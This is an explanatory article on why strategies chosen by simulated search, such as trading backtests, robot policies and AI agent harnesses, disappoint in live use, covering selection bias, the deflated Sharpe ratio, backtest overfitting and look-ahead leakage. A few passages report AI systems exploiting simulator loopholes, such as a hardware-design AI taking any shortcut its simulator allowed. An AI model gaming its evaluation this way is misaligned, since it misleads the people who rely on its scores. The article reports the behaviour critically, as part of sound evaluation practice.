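# Validating strategies found in simulation before live deployment

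## What simulated search is and how its winners fail

Simulated search is a method for finding a good strategy by trying many on a computer before using any for real. A strategy is a rule that fixes what to do in each situation. (In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, it is called a policy.) A simulator is anything that stands in for the real setting during the search, such as a physics engine, a replay of old market prices, or a set of automatically graded test tasks. Traders, robot engineers and developers of AI agents all use this method, and all find that the strategy with the best simulated score often does worse in real use, sometimes far worse. Validation means finding out, before a strategy goes live, whether its score will hold up.

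The search is a loop in which a program proposes a candidate strategy and the simulator runs it to produce a score. Each scoring is called a trial. The program keeps the best candidates, varies them, and scores the new versions until time or money runs out. Some simpler searches try every combination of a few settings. In reinforcement learning, the program usually keeps a single strategy and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to raise the score. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version from research on computer systems, in which language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) write the candidate designs, a simulator predicts how fast each would run, and the scores determine which designs the models modify next.

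People search in simulation because searching in the real world is slow, expensive or dangerous. A two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*). On hardware, that would take months of continuous running, wear out the machine and require someone to reset it after each fall. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles on real roads, and under some assumptions hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety.

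### Three searches

A backtest simulates running a trading strategy on past market data. Its usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The ratio is usually stated per year. A fund that beats the risk-free rate by 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

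In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) tried 8,800 monthly trading rules on 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, which they had generated as a random walk so that no rule had any real edge. Each rule fixed the business day on which to enter the market, how long to stay in, the loss at which to get out, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule entered on the eleventh business day, held for four days, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The chance that the rule's true Sharpe ratio was below zero was under 1%, according to a significance test that did not adjust for the other 8,799 rules.

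That 1.27 is an in-sample score, computed on the data the researchers used to choose the rule. An out-of-sample score comes from data that played no part in the choice, such as a fifth year of prices. On a random walk, the expected out-of-sample Sharpe ratio is zero. If the researchers had set aside that fifth year before the search for testing the winner, it would have been a holdout. A holdout can also consist of test tasks or of random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a simulator.

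Traders cannot easily do without backtests because live evidence accumulates slowly. Gencay (2026) calculates in *What survives honest evaluation?* that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs roughly eleven years of out-of-sample data before its estimated Sharpe ratio is two standard errors above zero.

Robots give quicker feedback than trading does, because a policy that cannot walk fails soon after someone switches the robot on. The simulator in this case is a physics engine, software that computes how bodies move and collide. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that running thousands of simulated robots in parallel could cut training time to minutes. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, did the same for full humanoids on one consumer graphics card. Their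 score rewarded a simulated robot for moving at the commanded speed and staying up, and took points off for crossed feet, a leaning torso or jerky motion. During training, the simulator pushed the robots every few seconds and varied friction, mass and the delay in the motors. The team then ran the resulting policies on two commercial humanoids. They describe such work as a cycle in which engineers train a policy, put it on the robot, see where the simulation was wrong, correct the simulator and train again.

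The newest of the three cases concerns language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by running commands, editing files or using other tools. The prompts, tools and code around the model make up its harness. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models rewrite their own harnesses while the models stayed fixed. One of their simulators was a set of 64 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. In each round they ran the agent, sorted its failures by cause, asked the same model for several small edits to the harness, and scored each edited version. For MiniMax M2.5, one successful edit added an instruction to create a first version of the required output file as early as possible. Another warned the agent after 50 tool messages that it seemed to be stuck in a loop. The pass rate rose from 42.2% to 53.9%.

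In such a search, the incumbent is the strategy now in use, here the harness at the start of a round. A candidate is a strategy that might replace it, here an edited harness. To replace the incumbent, a candidate must pass a validation gate, which is a test with a threshold fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues split the tasks into two groups and showed the proposing model only the failures from one of them. They accepted an edit if it passed more tasks in at least one group and no fewer in the other, so an edit that gained five tasks in one group but lost one in the other would fail. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports that the third and fourth rounds of edits to a company's digital-avatar agent lowered its accuracy, its effectiveness or both, so the developers kept the incumbent from the second round.

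All of the final harnesses in *Self-Harness* also did better on the hidden tasks, which the team calls held-out. But the team used scores on those tasks at the gate in every round, so the tasks helped pick the winner and the gains on them are not strictly out-of-sample. *Agentic Trading* (2026) contains a similar warning about trading agents that keep revising a strategy to raise its Sharpe ratio on validation data.

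### Four reasons a winner disappoints

Suppose a shop wants a rule for how many loaves to order each morning and when to mark down the leftovers. A programmer builds a simulator from last year's till records, tries 5,000 rules, and finds one that would have raised profit by 20%. The rule is to order 120 loaves and cut the price by 30% at five o'clock if more than 40 remain. The shop adopts it, but the extra profit either doesn't last or never appears. This could happen for four different reasons.

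The rule may have been lucky. Last year a few busy evenings happened to fall on days with more than 40 loaves left, and among 5,000 rules some will fit those evenings by accident. The gain vanishes on another year's records, even though the records are correct and the simulator is sound. The random-walk experiment is a pure example of this failure. Selection bias is the amount by which the best of many noisy scores overstates the winner's true quality, and it tends to grow with the number of trials.

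Information may have leaked into the simulation from later in the day. The stock figures in the records may include corrections that staff made after closing, once they had seen what sold. The simulated rule then acts at five o'clock on a number that nobody has until later. It will score well on every year whose records contain the same corrections, but it will lose that advantage on the first day of live use.

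The simulator may be wrong about how the world behaves, for example by assuming that a 30% discount always doubles sales or that throwing bread away costs nothing. A search is good at finding such errors because rules that exploit them score well. In robotics, *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of friction, which simulators often underestimate, so that the learned motor commands are too weak to get the real robot moving. Bao and colleagues note that many simulators treat motors as perfect sources of force, so training favours movements too aggressive or badly timed for real hardware. Some faults are loopholes, like those described in *ArchAgent* (2026), where an AI system for designing computer hardware took any shortcut its simulator allowed.

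A rule can also fail because people react to it, even if the records are clean and the simulator was accurate for last year. Regular customers might learn that bread gets cheap at five and stop buying it at noon, and the bakery across the road might start its own discount at half past four. The gain would be real at first and then fade. A backtest misses these reactions too, because past prices don't change however much the strategy buys. Gencay's simulator covers part of the problem by charging large trades extra for moving the price, but that charge cannot represent a rival who notices the strategy and copies it.

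Customer reactions differ from the simulator's other omissions because they can't be checked against past records. Such a check can uncover a wrong assumption about waste, but no record exists of how customers respond to a rule nobody has used. It is also easy to blame a reaction when the cause was luck. Bailey and colleagues argue that when an overfitted seasonal trading rule stops working, the effect it relied on was never there, though people usually say that the market found the effect and competed it away.

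Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, divide the subject differently. They define the gap for a strategy π as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π),

where ψₛ is its score in simulation and ψᵣ its score on the same measure in reality. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap. Liu and colleagues trace it to four places where the two settings can differ:

- Observation is what the agent receives. When users wrote in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5%.
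- Action is what the agent can do. A real list of tools may contain confusing near-duplicates that the test list lacked.
- Transition is what happens next. A real web service sometimes times out.
- Reward is what counts as success. A benchmark may ignore the cost and delay of each call.

This scheme helps locate a fault. Leakage fits under observation, because the strategy receives information in simulation that it won't have live. A world that reacts to the strategy fits under transition. Luck doesn't fit under any of them, because a simulator could match reality in all four respects and still give noisy scores, and the best of 5,000 noisy scores would tend to be too high.

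### Why one remedy is not enough

Gencay tested whether correcting for luck also catches leakage. One trading strategy in the experiment received the next day's return in advance, which is a blatant leak. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in-sample and 51.5 on the held-out years. It passed the deflated Sharpe ratio, a statistical test whose threshold rises with the number of strategies tried, with the maximum score of 1.00. The held-out years didn't expose the leak because they contained it too.

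Even without access to future data, a search can pick a strategy that does much worse out of sample. Gencay had a language model build strategies only from approved parts, none of which could use future data. The best of about 100 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in sample and 0.18 on four held-out years. An equal-weight portfolio of the same stocks fell from 1.15 to 0.60 over the same periods, so a poorer market may explain some of the drop.

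The shop is in the same position. Testing on a second year of till records will probably expose a rule that won by luck, but if the simulator still assumes that discounts double sales, the new test will repeat that error. Correcting the assumption doesn't remove the problem of luck, because the shop is still picking the best of 5,000 rules on one year of records. Neither step shows what the bakery across the road will do, so the shop also has to try the rule in a branch or two and watch.

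Hwang and colleagues note that a simulator error cancels out in comparisons if it shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, but can reverse the ranking if it favours some candidates. If the programmer forgot the rent, all 5,000 rules look too profitable by the same amount and the best is still the best. But rules that order too much will win if the simulator leaves out the cost of wasted bread. That omission would hardly matter in a search that varied only the colour of the discount sticker. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on AI-driven search in computer systems, makes the general point that how accurate a simulator needs to be depends on which solutions the search explores.

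For a similar reason, odd behaviour does not prove a winner invalid. Suppose that under the best rule, the shop orders 300 loaves every Friday and sells barely half of them. The programmer finds that the simulated supplier pays slightly more for returned loaves than the shop paid for them. The profit is imaginary if that price is a typing error, but real if the supplier's contract contains such a clause, though the supplier may change the terms once it notices.

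Muratore and colleagues mention simulated agents that learned to exploit a physics engine for an unexpected advantage. They consider this interesting in a study that stays inside the simulation but highly undesirable when the policy has to run on a robot, since real physics does not share the engine's flaws. A program that learns to play a video game, however, may go on to play the same software, bugs included, so its exploits could still work there, although other players may not accept them. Judging an exploit therefore requires reading the contract or inspecting the released game to check whether the live setting has the same rule, because another run of the simulator will only reproduce the exploit.

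## Why the best of many simulated results is too good

The best score from a large batch of simulated strategies is too high on average, even when the simulator is accurate and its records are clean. A simulated score equals the strategy's true quality plus an error that depends on which years, tasks or random seeds were in the test. For one strategy picked in advance, the error averages zero. But the strategy that ranks first in a large batch usually does so partly because its error was favourable, and larger batches tend to contain larger favourable errors.

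How much the best score overstates a candidate's true performance depends on how large the test's errors are compared with the real differences between candidates. Suppose the true yearly Sharpe ratios of a batch of trading strategies vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the test adds errors with a standard deviation of 0.45. If both are normally distributed, the best guess of a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.45²), or 31%, of its score. A winner that scored 1.2 would have a true ratio of 0.37 on average. A trader has only one market history to test on, but a robot engineer can shrink the errors by running each policy thousands more times, and can rerun the winner on fresh random seeds to get a fair score. Training on a limited sample of simulator settings still brings back a similar bias.

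### The best of N worthless strategies

Bailey and colleagues, who ran the 8,800 rules on a random walk, also worked out how good the luckiest strategy should look. Suppose that N strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. The expected value of the highest score is then approximately

√V · [(1 − γ) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

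V is the variance of the estimated Sharpe ratios, so √V is the typical size of an error. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 because 99% of standard normal draws fall below 2.33. e is about 2.718, and γ, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, is about 0.577. The first term in the brackets uses the level that one draw in N exceeds. The expected maximum is somewhat higher, and the second term accounts for the difference. The weights come from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many normal draws.

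A researcher who tests 100 worthless strategies on five years of data should expect the best to show a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.13, which many investors would consider good. For 100 strategies, the two values of Φ⁻¹ in the formula are 2.33 and 2.68, and their weighted average is 2.53. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, which is 0.447 for five years, and 2.53 × 0.447 = 1.13. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a blog post with code, checks the formula against 10,000 simulated batches of 100 strategies. The average maximum was 2.50 standard errors, compared with 2.53 from the formula.

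The approximation needs a large N. At N = 1 it fails, because Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity while the expected score of a single worthless strategy is zero. At N = 10 it gives 1.57 standard errors, close to the true value of 1.54.

The expected best Sharpe ratio rises quickly over the first trials and then more slowly. Over five years of data, it is 0.70 for 10 trials, 1.13 for 100 and 1.73 for 10,000. Because most of the increase comes early, a researcher who tried only a few dozen variants has no reason to feel safe. Bailey and colleagues solve the formula for the number of years to get a minimum backtest length. With five years of data, 45 independent trials of strategies with no real edge are enough to produce an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1. With two years, seven are enough. They call the minimum length a necessary condition, since a longer backtest can still mislead.

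### Counting the trials

The trials in a real search are rarely independent. A hundred copies of one strategy count as a single trial, and a hundred strategies that partly overlap count as somewhere between one and a hundred. If every pair among the 100 worthless strategies had a correlation of 0.5, half the variance of their errors would come from a shared component that moves all the scores together without raising any one above the others. The expected best score would drop from 1.13 to 0.80, the same as for about 16 independent strategies, so the effective number of trials would be about 16.

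The random-walk experiment shows how much overlap between rules can matter. For 8,800 independent rules and four years of data, the formula gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of about 1.9. The actual best was 1.27, roughly what 100 independent rules would produce. One run can't establish that number, but a result below 1.9 makes sense because a rule that buys on the eleventh business day and holds for four days makes nearly the same trades as one that holds for five.

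Researchers estimate the effective number of trials from the strategies' returns. Bailey and colleagues suggest principal component analysis, which finds how many independent patterns account for most of the variation. CXO Advisory describes a 2018 method that clusters backtests by the correlation of their returns and treats each cluster as one trial. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) also uses an effective count instead of the raw one. The adjustment is reasonable, but the researcher has to choose how to make it, and a lower count makes any strategy look better.

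The raw count of trials can also be too low, because it misses trials hidden in a strategy that combines several signals. In *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals* (Novy-Marx, 2015), the signals were random numbers assigned to each stock every June. An investor who tests 20 such signals and combines the best three gets a backtest almost as inflated as if they had picked the single best of 8,000 (20³) signals. Some of the bias remains even if the investor keeps every signal, because they use past returns to decide whether a high value means buy or sell. Five signals whose average returns are each one standard error above zero look statistically significant when combined.

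Bailey and colleagues compare leaving trials unreported to an old fraud. A manager e-mails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half of them that prices will rise and the other half that prices will fall. Each month he drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and splits the rest in the same way. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to hand over their savings. Fund companies do something similar, perhaps innocently, when they close funds that performed badly and keep selling the others.

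When a paper discloses how many candidates were tested, readers can at least correct for the selection themselves. *VST* (2026), a paper on AI agents that discover trading signals, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios and states that selection has inflated this figure. Its confidence interval reflects only the variation within those 20 and does not account for the 832 portfolios left out. Counting the trials is even harder when each new candidate builds on the test results of earlier ones, as in the harness searches, because the trials are then neither independent nor fixed in advance.

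### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected best into a test. Instead of asking whether the winner's Sharpe ratio is convincingly above zero, they ask whether it is convincingly above SR₀, the expected best of N worthless strategies:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃·SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)·SR²) )

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, for instance per day, and SR₀ is the threshold in the same units. T is the number of returns. γ₃ and γ₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns, and are unrelated to the constant γ above. Φ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, and a common pass mark is 0.95.

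Skewness measures lopsidedness. A strategy that in effect sells insurance against market crashes earns a little in most months and occasionally loses a great deal, so its skewness is negative. Its record looks excellent if the test period contains no crash. Kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher for returns with "fat tails". Negative skewness and high kurtosis make the estimated Sharpe ratio less reliable. In the formula, they increase the denominator and pull the result towards 0.5.

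*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the example of a fund with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years of monthly returns. Against a threshold of zero, the fund would score 0.982 if its returns were normally distributed, but its actual skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2 lower the score to 0.913. A third year of equally good returns would raise it to 0.953.

In the blog post's example, a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days is the best of 100 trials, whose Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5. The threshold is therefore √0.5 × 2.53, or 1.79. With a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.90, so the strategy fails, though it would have passed easily against a threshold of zero.

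The post wrongly describes this result as a 90% chance that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is positive. The figure means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would score below 2.5 about 90% of the time. The chance that the strategy is good also depends on how many good strategies there were to find. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five frequent errors in using the ratio.

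With many trials and little data, almost nothing can pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) describes an evaluation with 545 logged trials and 139 test days. The threshold Sharpe ratio was 0.26 per day, or more than 4 per year, and none of the portfolios came close to it. Most of the logged trials had no Sharpe ratio of their own, so V had to come from the standard theory of estimation error rather than from the spread of the trials' scores.

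A test this strict will also reject good strategies. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, measured this effect by planting real edges in simulated data. Each run had 40 strategies, five of them with a true edge, and 322 days of data for choosing among them. One method took the highest Sharpe ratio. The other, the gate, first required a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95 and three simpler checks. When the true edge was modest, at about 1.4 standard errors above zero, the first method picked a worthless strategy in 24% of runs. The gate never did, but it accepted a strategy in only 4.7% of runs. When the edge was twice as strong, the first method was wrong in just 1% of runs, while the gate still rejected every strategy in about 40%. So the gate is worth using when real effects are weak and a bad choice would lose a lot of money.

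Zheng also found that the deflated Sharpe ratio can reject good strategies when all the candidates rise and fall with the market, because these shared swings hide the differences between them. In simulations that used real market returns, the test at first rejected every strategy with a true edge, even an edge of four standard errors. A researcher who saw only this result might have concluded that the candidates were poor. After Zheng subtracted the market's return from each strategy's, the test accepted a truly good strategy in 98% of runs with an edge of that size.

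### The probability of backtest overfitting

The deflated Sharpe ratio relies on a trial count and a theory about the errors. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) proposed a method that needs only the series of returns for every strategy tried. It estimates the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), which is the chance that the strategy with the best in-sample score ranks below the median of all the candidates out of sample. If picking the winner were no better than choosing a strategy at random, PBO would be about 50%.

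Most traders guard against luck with a single holdout, but Bailey and colleagues distrust this method. Market history is public, so a researcher who sets aside the last three years already knows roughly what happened in them and may unintentionally design for it. A short holdout is also noisy and can reject a good strategy or pass a bad one. Bailey and colleagues cite advice not to use a holdout when the whole backtest has fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. A longer holdout takes data away from the search, often the most recent and most relevant data.

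They also object that a holdout does not account for the number of trials, but this argument is weaker. If the researcher has never used the holdout before and tests only the final winner on it, the score is unbiased no matter how many candidates were tried, though it may still be too noisy to support a conclusion.

Their own procedure, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV), replaces the single split with many. Suppose a researcher has tried four strategies over four years, with these profits in thousands of dollars:

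| Strategy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| B | −2 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Strategy A has the highest total, but it made all its money in the first year. The researcher splits the four years into two years for selection and two for testing, in all six possible ways. For each split, the researcher picks the most profitable strategy in the selection years and finds its rank in the testing years, where 1 is the worst and 4 the best. Dividing this rank by the number of strategies plus one gives the relative rank ω. The logit λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)) is negative whenever the selected strategy ranks below the median.

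| Years for choosing | Winner | Years for testing | Profit in test | Rank in test | ω | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A | 3, 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 1, 3 | A | 2, 4 | −3 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 1, 4 | A | 2, 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 2, 3 | C | 1, 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 2, 4 | B | 1, 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 3, 4 | C | 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |

PBO is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less. In this example it is four out of six, or 67%, and choosing by past profit does worse than choosing at random. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a result if PBO exceeds 5%.

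A real application uses more blocks, such as sixteen, which give 12,870 splits. With four years of daily data, each block then covers a quarter, long enough to preserve weekly and monthly patterns. The score can be the Sharpe ratio or any other measure that makes sense on part of the data. Both halves have the same length, and each is used once for choosing and once for testing, so a lasting difference between two periods can't by itself explain a drop in the score.

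The procedure gave a PBO of 55% for the random-walk search, as it should when there is no real pattern to find. Bailey and colleagues then generated a second series with a real monthly pattern by raising returns on the first five days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best rule had an in-sample Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher than the 1.27 from pure noise, but PBO fell to 13%.

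Luck alone does not explain PBO values well above 50%. Selection by itself brings the winner's later results down only to its true quality. But if good periods tend to precede bad ones, the winner is likely to do worse than its rivals. Bailey and colleagues created an extreme case by adjusting 100 random series so that each had a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole period. A strategy that did well in one half then had to do badly in the other, and PBO approached 100%. They argue that bursting bubbles and overcrowded trades cause similar reversals in real markets.

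PBO measures only how strategies rank against each other, so it can be low even when the winner loses money. If one strategy loses $1,000 every year and all the others lose $5,000, the first strategy ranks first in every half and PBO is zero. Bailey and colleagues therefore also report the probability of loss, which is the share of splits in which the winner loses money in the test half. PBO will also be high if all the candidates are good and nearly equal, because their order will change from half to half.

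PBO also depends on which strategies go into the table. Leaving out failed trials makes PBO too low, and adding strategies that never had a chance makes the winner look more reliable than it is. When each step of a search builds on the last, Bailey and colleagues would enter only the search's end point, whereas Gencay entered every logged trial of the language-model searches. Researchers should not use PBO to choose between strategies, because the search would then overfit to PBO.

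The large number of splits can give a false sense of precision. Bailey and colleagues put the sampling error with 12,870 splits at less than one percentage point, but their calculation treats the splits as independent. Any two test halves share, on average, four of their eight blocks. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises the method for this overlap. In simulations with known answers, the average PBO over 1,000 data sets was usually within a few percentage points of the correct value, and most errors were on the cautious side. However, a trader has only one data set, and its PBO can be further off than the average.

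### How far real strategies fall

Quantopian ran a website where the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. Its researchers Wiecki, Campbell, Lent and Stauth compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with at least six months of later results. The backtest Sharpe ratio accounted for less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance (R² < 0.025), according to Quantpedia's *Quantopian’s Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms*.

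That number makes backtests look worse than they are, because the later results were themselves mostly noise. Over six months, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1.4. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even a backtest that measured them exactly would have reached an R² of only about 0.11 over such a period.

The more backtests a user had run, the further the algorithm's later Sharpe ratio fell short of its backtest. This finding bears more directly on selection, because a general change in the market would not obviously hit heavy users of backtests harder, though they may also have favoured different kinds of strategy. The researchers saw no sign of the reversals that would make good backtests predict bad results. A machine-learning model that used many features of each backtest gave better predictions, with an R² of 0.17 on algorithms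 left out of its training. The researchers caution that it may have learned which types of strategy suited that period.

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez used longer live records, averaging 4.6 years, for 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted. The backtests averaged 10.7 years. The median fall in the Sharpe ratio from backtest to live trading was 73%, according to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018). LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives the median Sharpe ratios as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. Only 18 strategies matched or beat their backtests, and 65 (30%) had a negative Sharpe ratio after launch. About a quarter of the strategies would have had a negative ratio by chance even if every one had a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, so the 65 are weaker evidence against the strategies than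 they seem.

Selection could account for the whole fall. Over 10.7 years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.31. If a bank tried about 300 independent variants of an idea, each with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, the best one would have an expected simulated Sharpe ratio of about 1.20, according to the formula for the expected best. Banks don't publish how many variants they try, so this shows only that selection is a possible explanation.

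Two of the study's other results support the same conclusion. The fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies, which have the most settings to adjust, than for the simplest. MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median fall was still 62% when Suhonen and colleagues compared only the three years before launch with the three years after. A slow change in markets should have caused a much smaller fall over such a short period. However, a bank may choose to launch a strategy just after an unusually good run, which is another kind of selection.

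LeCompte warns that some of the fall may come from traders adapting. The best evidence on how much each cause contributes comes from a different group of strategies. McLean and Pontiff, cited by Zheng, followed 97 published predictors of stock returns. Returns were 26% lower after the original researchers' data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. Few outsiders could have copied the idea before publication, so 26% is a rough upper limit on the fall due to luck and selection. The further fall came once anyone could read about the predictor and trade on it. The split may be different for the banks' strategies, which came from commercial searches of unknown size.

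*Equity Strategy Backtesting* tests the remedies on a newer and much larger collection of backtests. It combines the deflated Sharpe ratio, PBO and other statistics into a single robustness grade, calibrated on 359,062 backtests. In a test on real markets specified in advance, Zheng reports that the rank correlation between the grade and later performance was 0.013, too small to distinguish from zero. The paper therefore offers the grade as a way to audit and report backtests and does not claim that it predicts returns.

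## Simulations that leak information from the future

A backtest replays a period whose outcome is already known, and parts of that outcome can leak into the strategy's inputs. This leakage, called look-ahead, can raise a score far more than luck does, and a strategy that benefits from it can still pass a holdout that contains the same leak. A backtest avoids look-ahead only if all the information behind each trade was available before the order's simulated fill time, and a single wrong date can violate that condition.

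### News, accounts and stock lists

Companies often publish their results after the stock market closes. Suppose a headline about strong earnings appears at 16:05 in New York, five minutes after the close. A backtest that matches headlines to prices by calendar date pairs the headline with that day's 16:00 price, simulates buying at that price, and records a profit from the jump that follows the news, even though nobody could have read the headline in time to make that trade.

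Wang (2026) measured the effect of this error in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, using a simple rule for trading large American stocks. The rule bought a stock for one day after a headline about an earnings beat or a raised forecast, and bet on a fall after a miss or a cut. With headlines matched by date and trades at the close, it earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade on 2026 data. With headlines matched by the minute and trades at the next open, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from trades on 178 headlines that appeared after the close, which earned 103 basis points per trade under the first method and lost 8.3 basis points under the second. *Agentic Trading* points out that even the correct minute may be too early, because a trading program receives an item some time after the publisher timestamps it.

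Revised data cause a similar problem. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million in February and cuts the figure to $60 million in August after finding an accounting error. A database that keeps only the latest version shows $60 million for February. In a backtest, a strategy that bets against the stock in February because profits look weak will gain when the stock falls in August. Storing every version with its release date prevents this. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that an agent's own notes need the same treatment, since a summary written after a trade can reveal how the trade ended.

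Hindsight can also enter through the list of stocks, an error called survivorship bias. A strategy that buys any stock after a 30% fall will look excellent when tested on today's largest companies, because the list leaves out companies that fell and never recovered. Wang's list held the 56 largest American companies of 2026. Held in equal amounts, they returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. In 2022 they lost 12.4% and the fund lost 18.6%, and in 2026 they did slightly worse than the fund. This shrinking advantage is consistent with hindsight, though equal weighting and the mix of industries may explain part of it. In *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) cite an estimate of 0.9% a year for survivorship bias in mutual funds and expect a larger effect for single stocks.

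Comparing a strategy with the average of the stocks on its own list removes some of the bias. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, examined 88 combinations of news type, direction and holding period on the same 56 stocks. Fourteen had average returns at least two standard errors from zero when measured against the S&P 500 fund, but only four did when measured against the average of the 56 stocks, about as many as chance would produce. The comparison still leaves out the missing companies, so a strategy of buying after bad news looks safer than it was.

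Some stock lists contain less obvious hindsight. Xu and colleagues found that the list for FinCon, a trading system with several cooperating agents, included only stocks with more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined. A company that became newsworthy during the test period was therefore more likely to qualify.

### Prices already past

Suppose a stock opens at $100 and closes at $106 on heavy volume. A careless backtest computes its signal from that day's closing price and volume, then buys at the $100 open. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of this error and four others on stocks from the S&P 500, with test years from 2016 to 2024. Their clean backtest used information up to one day's close and bought at the next day's open. They then changed one convention at a time and kept everything else fixed. The table shows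 the results for ridge regression, a linear prediction model, and for a fixed momentum rule that ranks stocks by their past 20-day return.

| Version of the backtest | Ridge regression | Momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (Sharpe ratio) | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| *Change in the Sharpe ratio after each error:* | | |
| Buys at the same day's open | +21.65 | +5.41 |
| Uses averages that reach three days ahead | +19.43 | 0.00 |
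| Buys at the same day's close | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Scales the inputs with data from all years | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Links similar stocks using later returns | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Buying at the open wrongly credits the strategy with the day's price move. The momentum rule gains because a stock that rises during the day moves up its ranking, and the backtest buys that stock at the open, before the rise. Ridge regression gains more because it learns to rely on the leaked prices. In every version the test years came after the training years, but this usual separation did not prevent the leak.

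Buying at the close made almost no difference here, because the strategy used no information later than the closing price. In Wang's headline rule, trades at the close were part of the problem because some of the news came out afterwards. Whether a fill is legitimate therefore depends on when the latest information behind the order became available.

The gains in the table are large enough that a careful researcher would notice them. Gencay advises anyone who sees a two-digit Sharpe ratio to suspect the data. But this check would miss a leak like the misdated headlines, because a profit of 0.32% per trade looks ordinary.

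### Outcomes that a language model remembers

A language model trained on text up to 2026 has training data that covers the events of 2020. If a backtest uses the model to decide whether to buy a retailer's stock the day before an earnings report in 2020, its answer may come from that training data, even if every file in the simulator carries the right date.

In the earnings study, Wang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna only a stock's ticker symbol and the dates of an earnings announcement, and asked which way the stock would move relative to the market. The model was right for 59.2% of the announcements before its training cutoff, the date its training text ends, and 53.3% of those after it. Over the whole sample, it was right 57.9% of the time. No agent that received news, competitors' results and other data did better than 54.5%.

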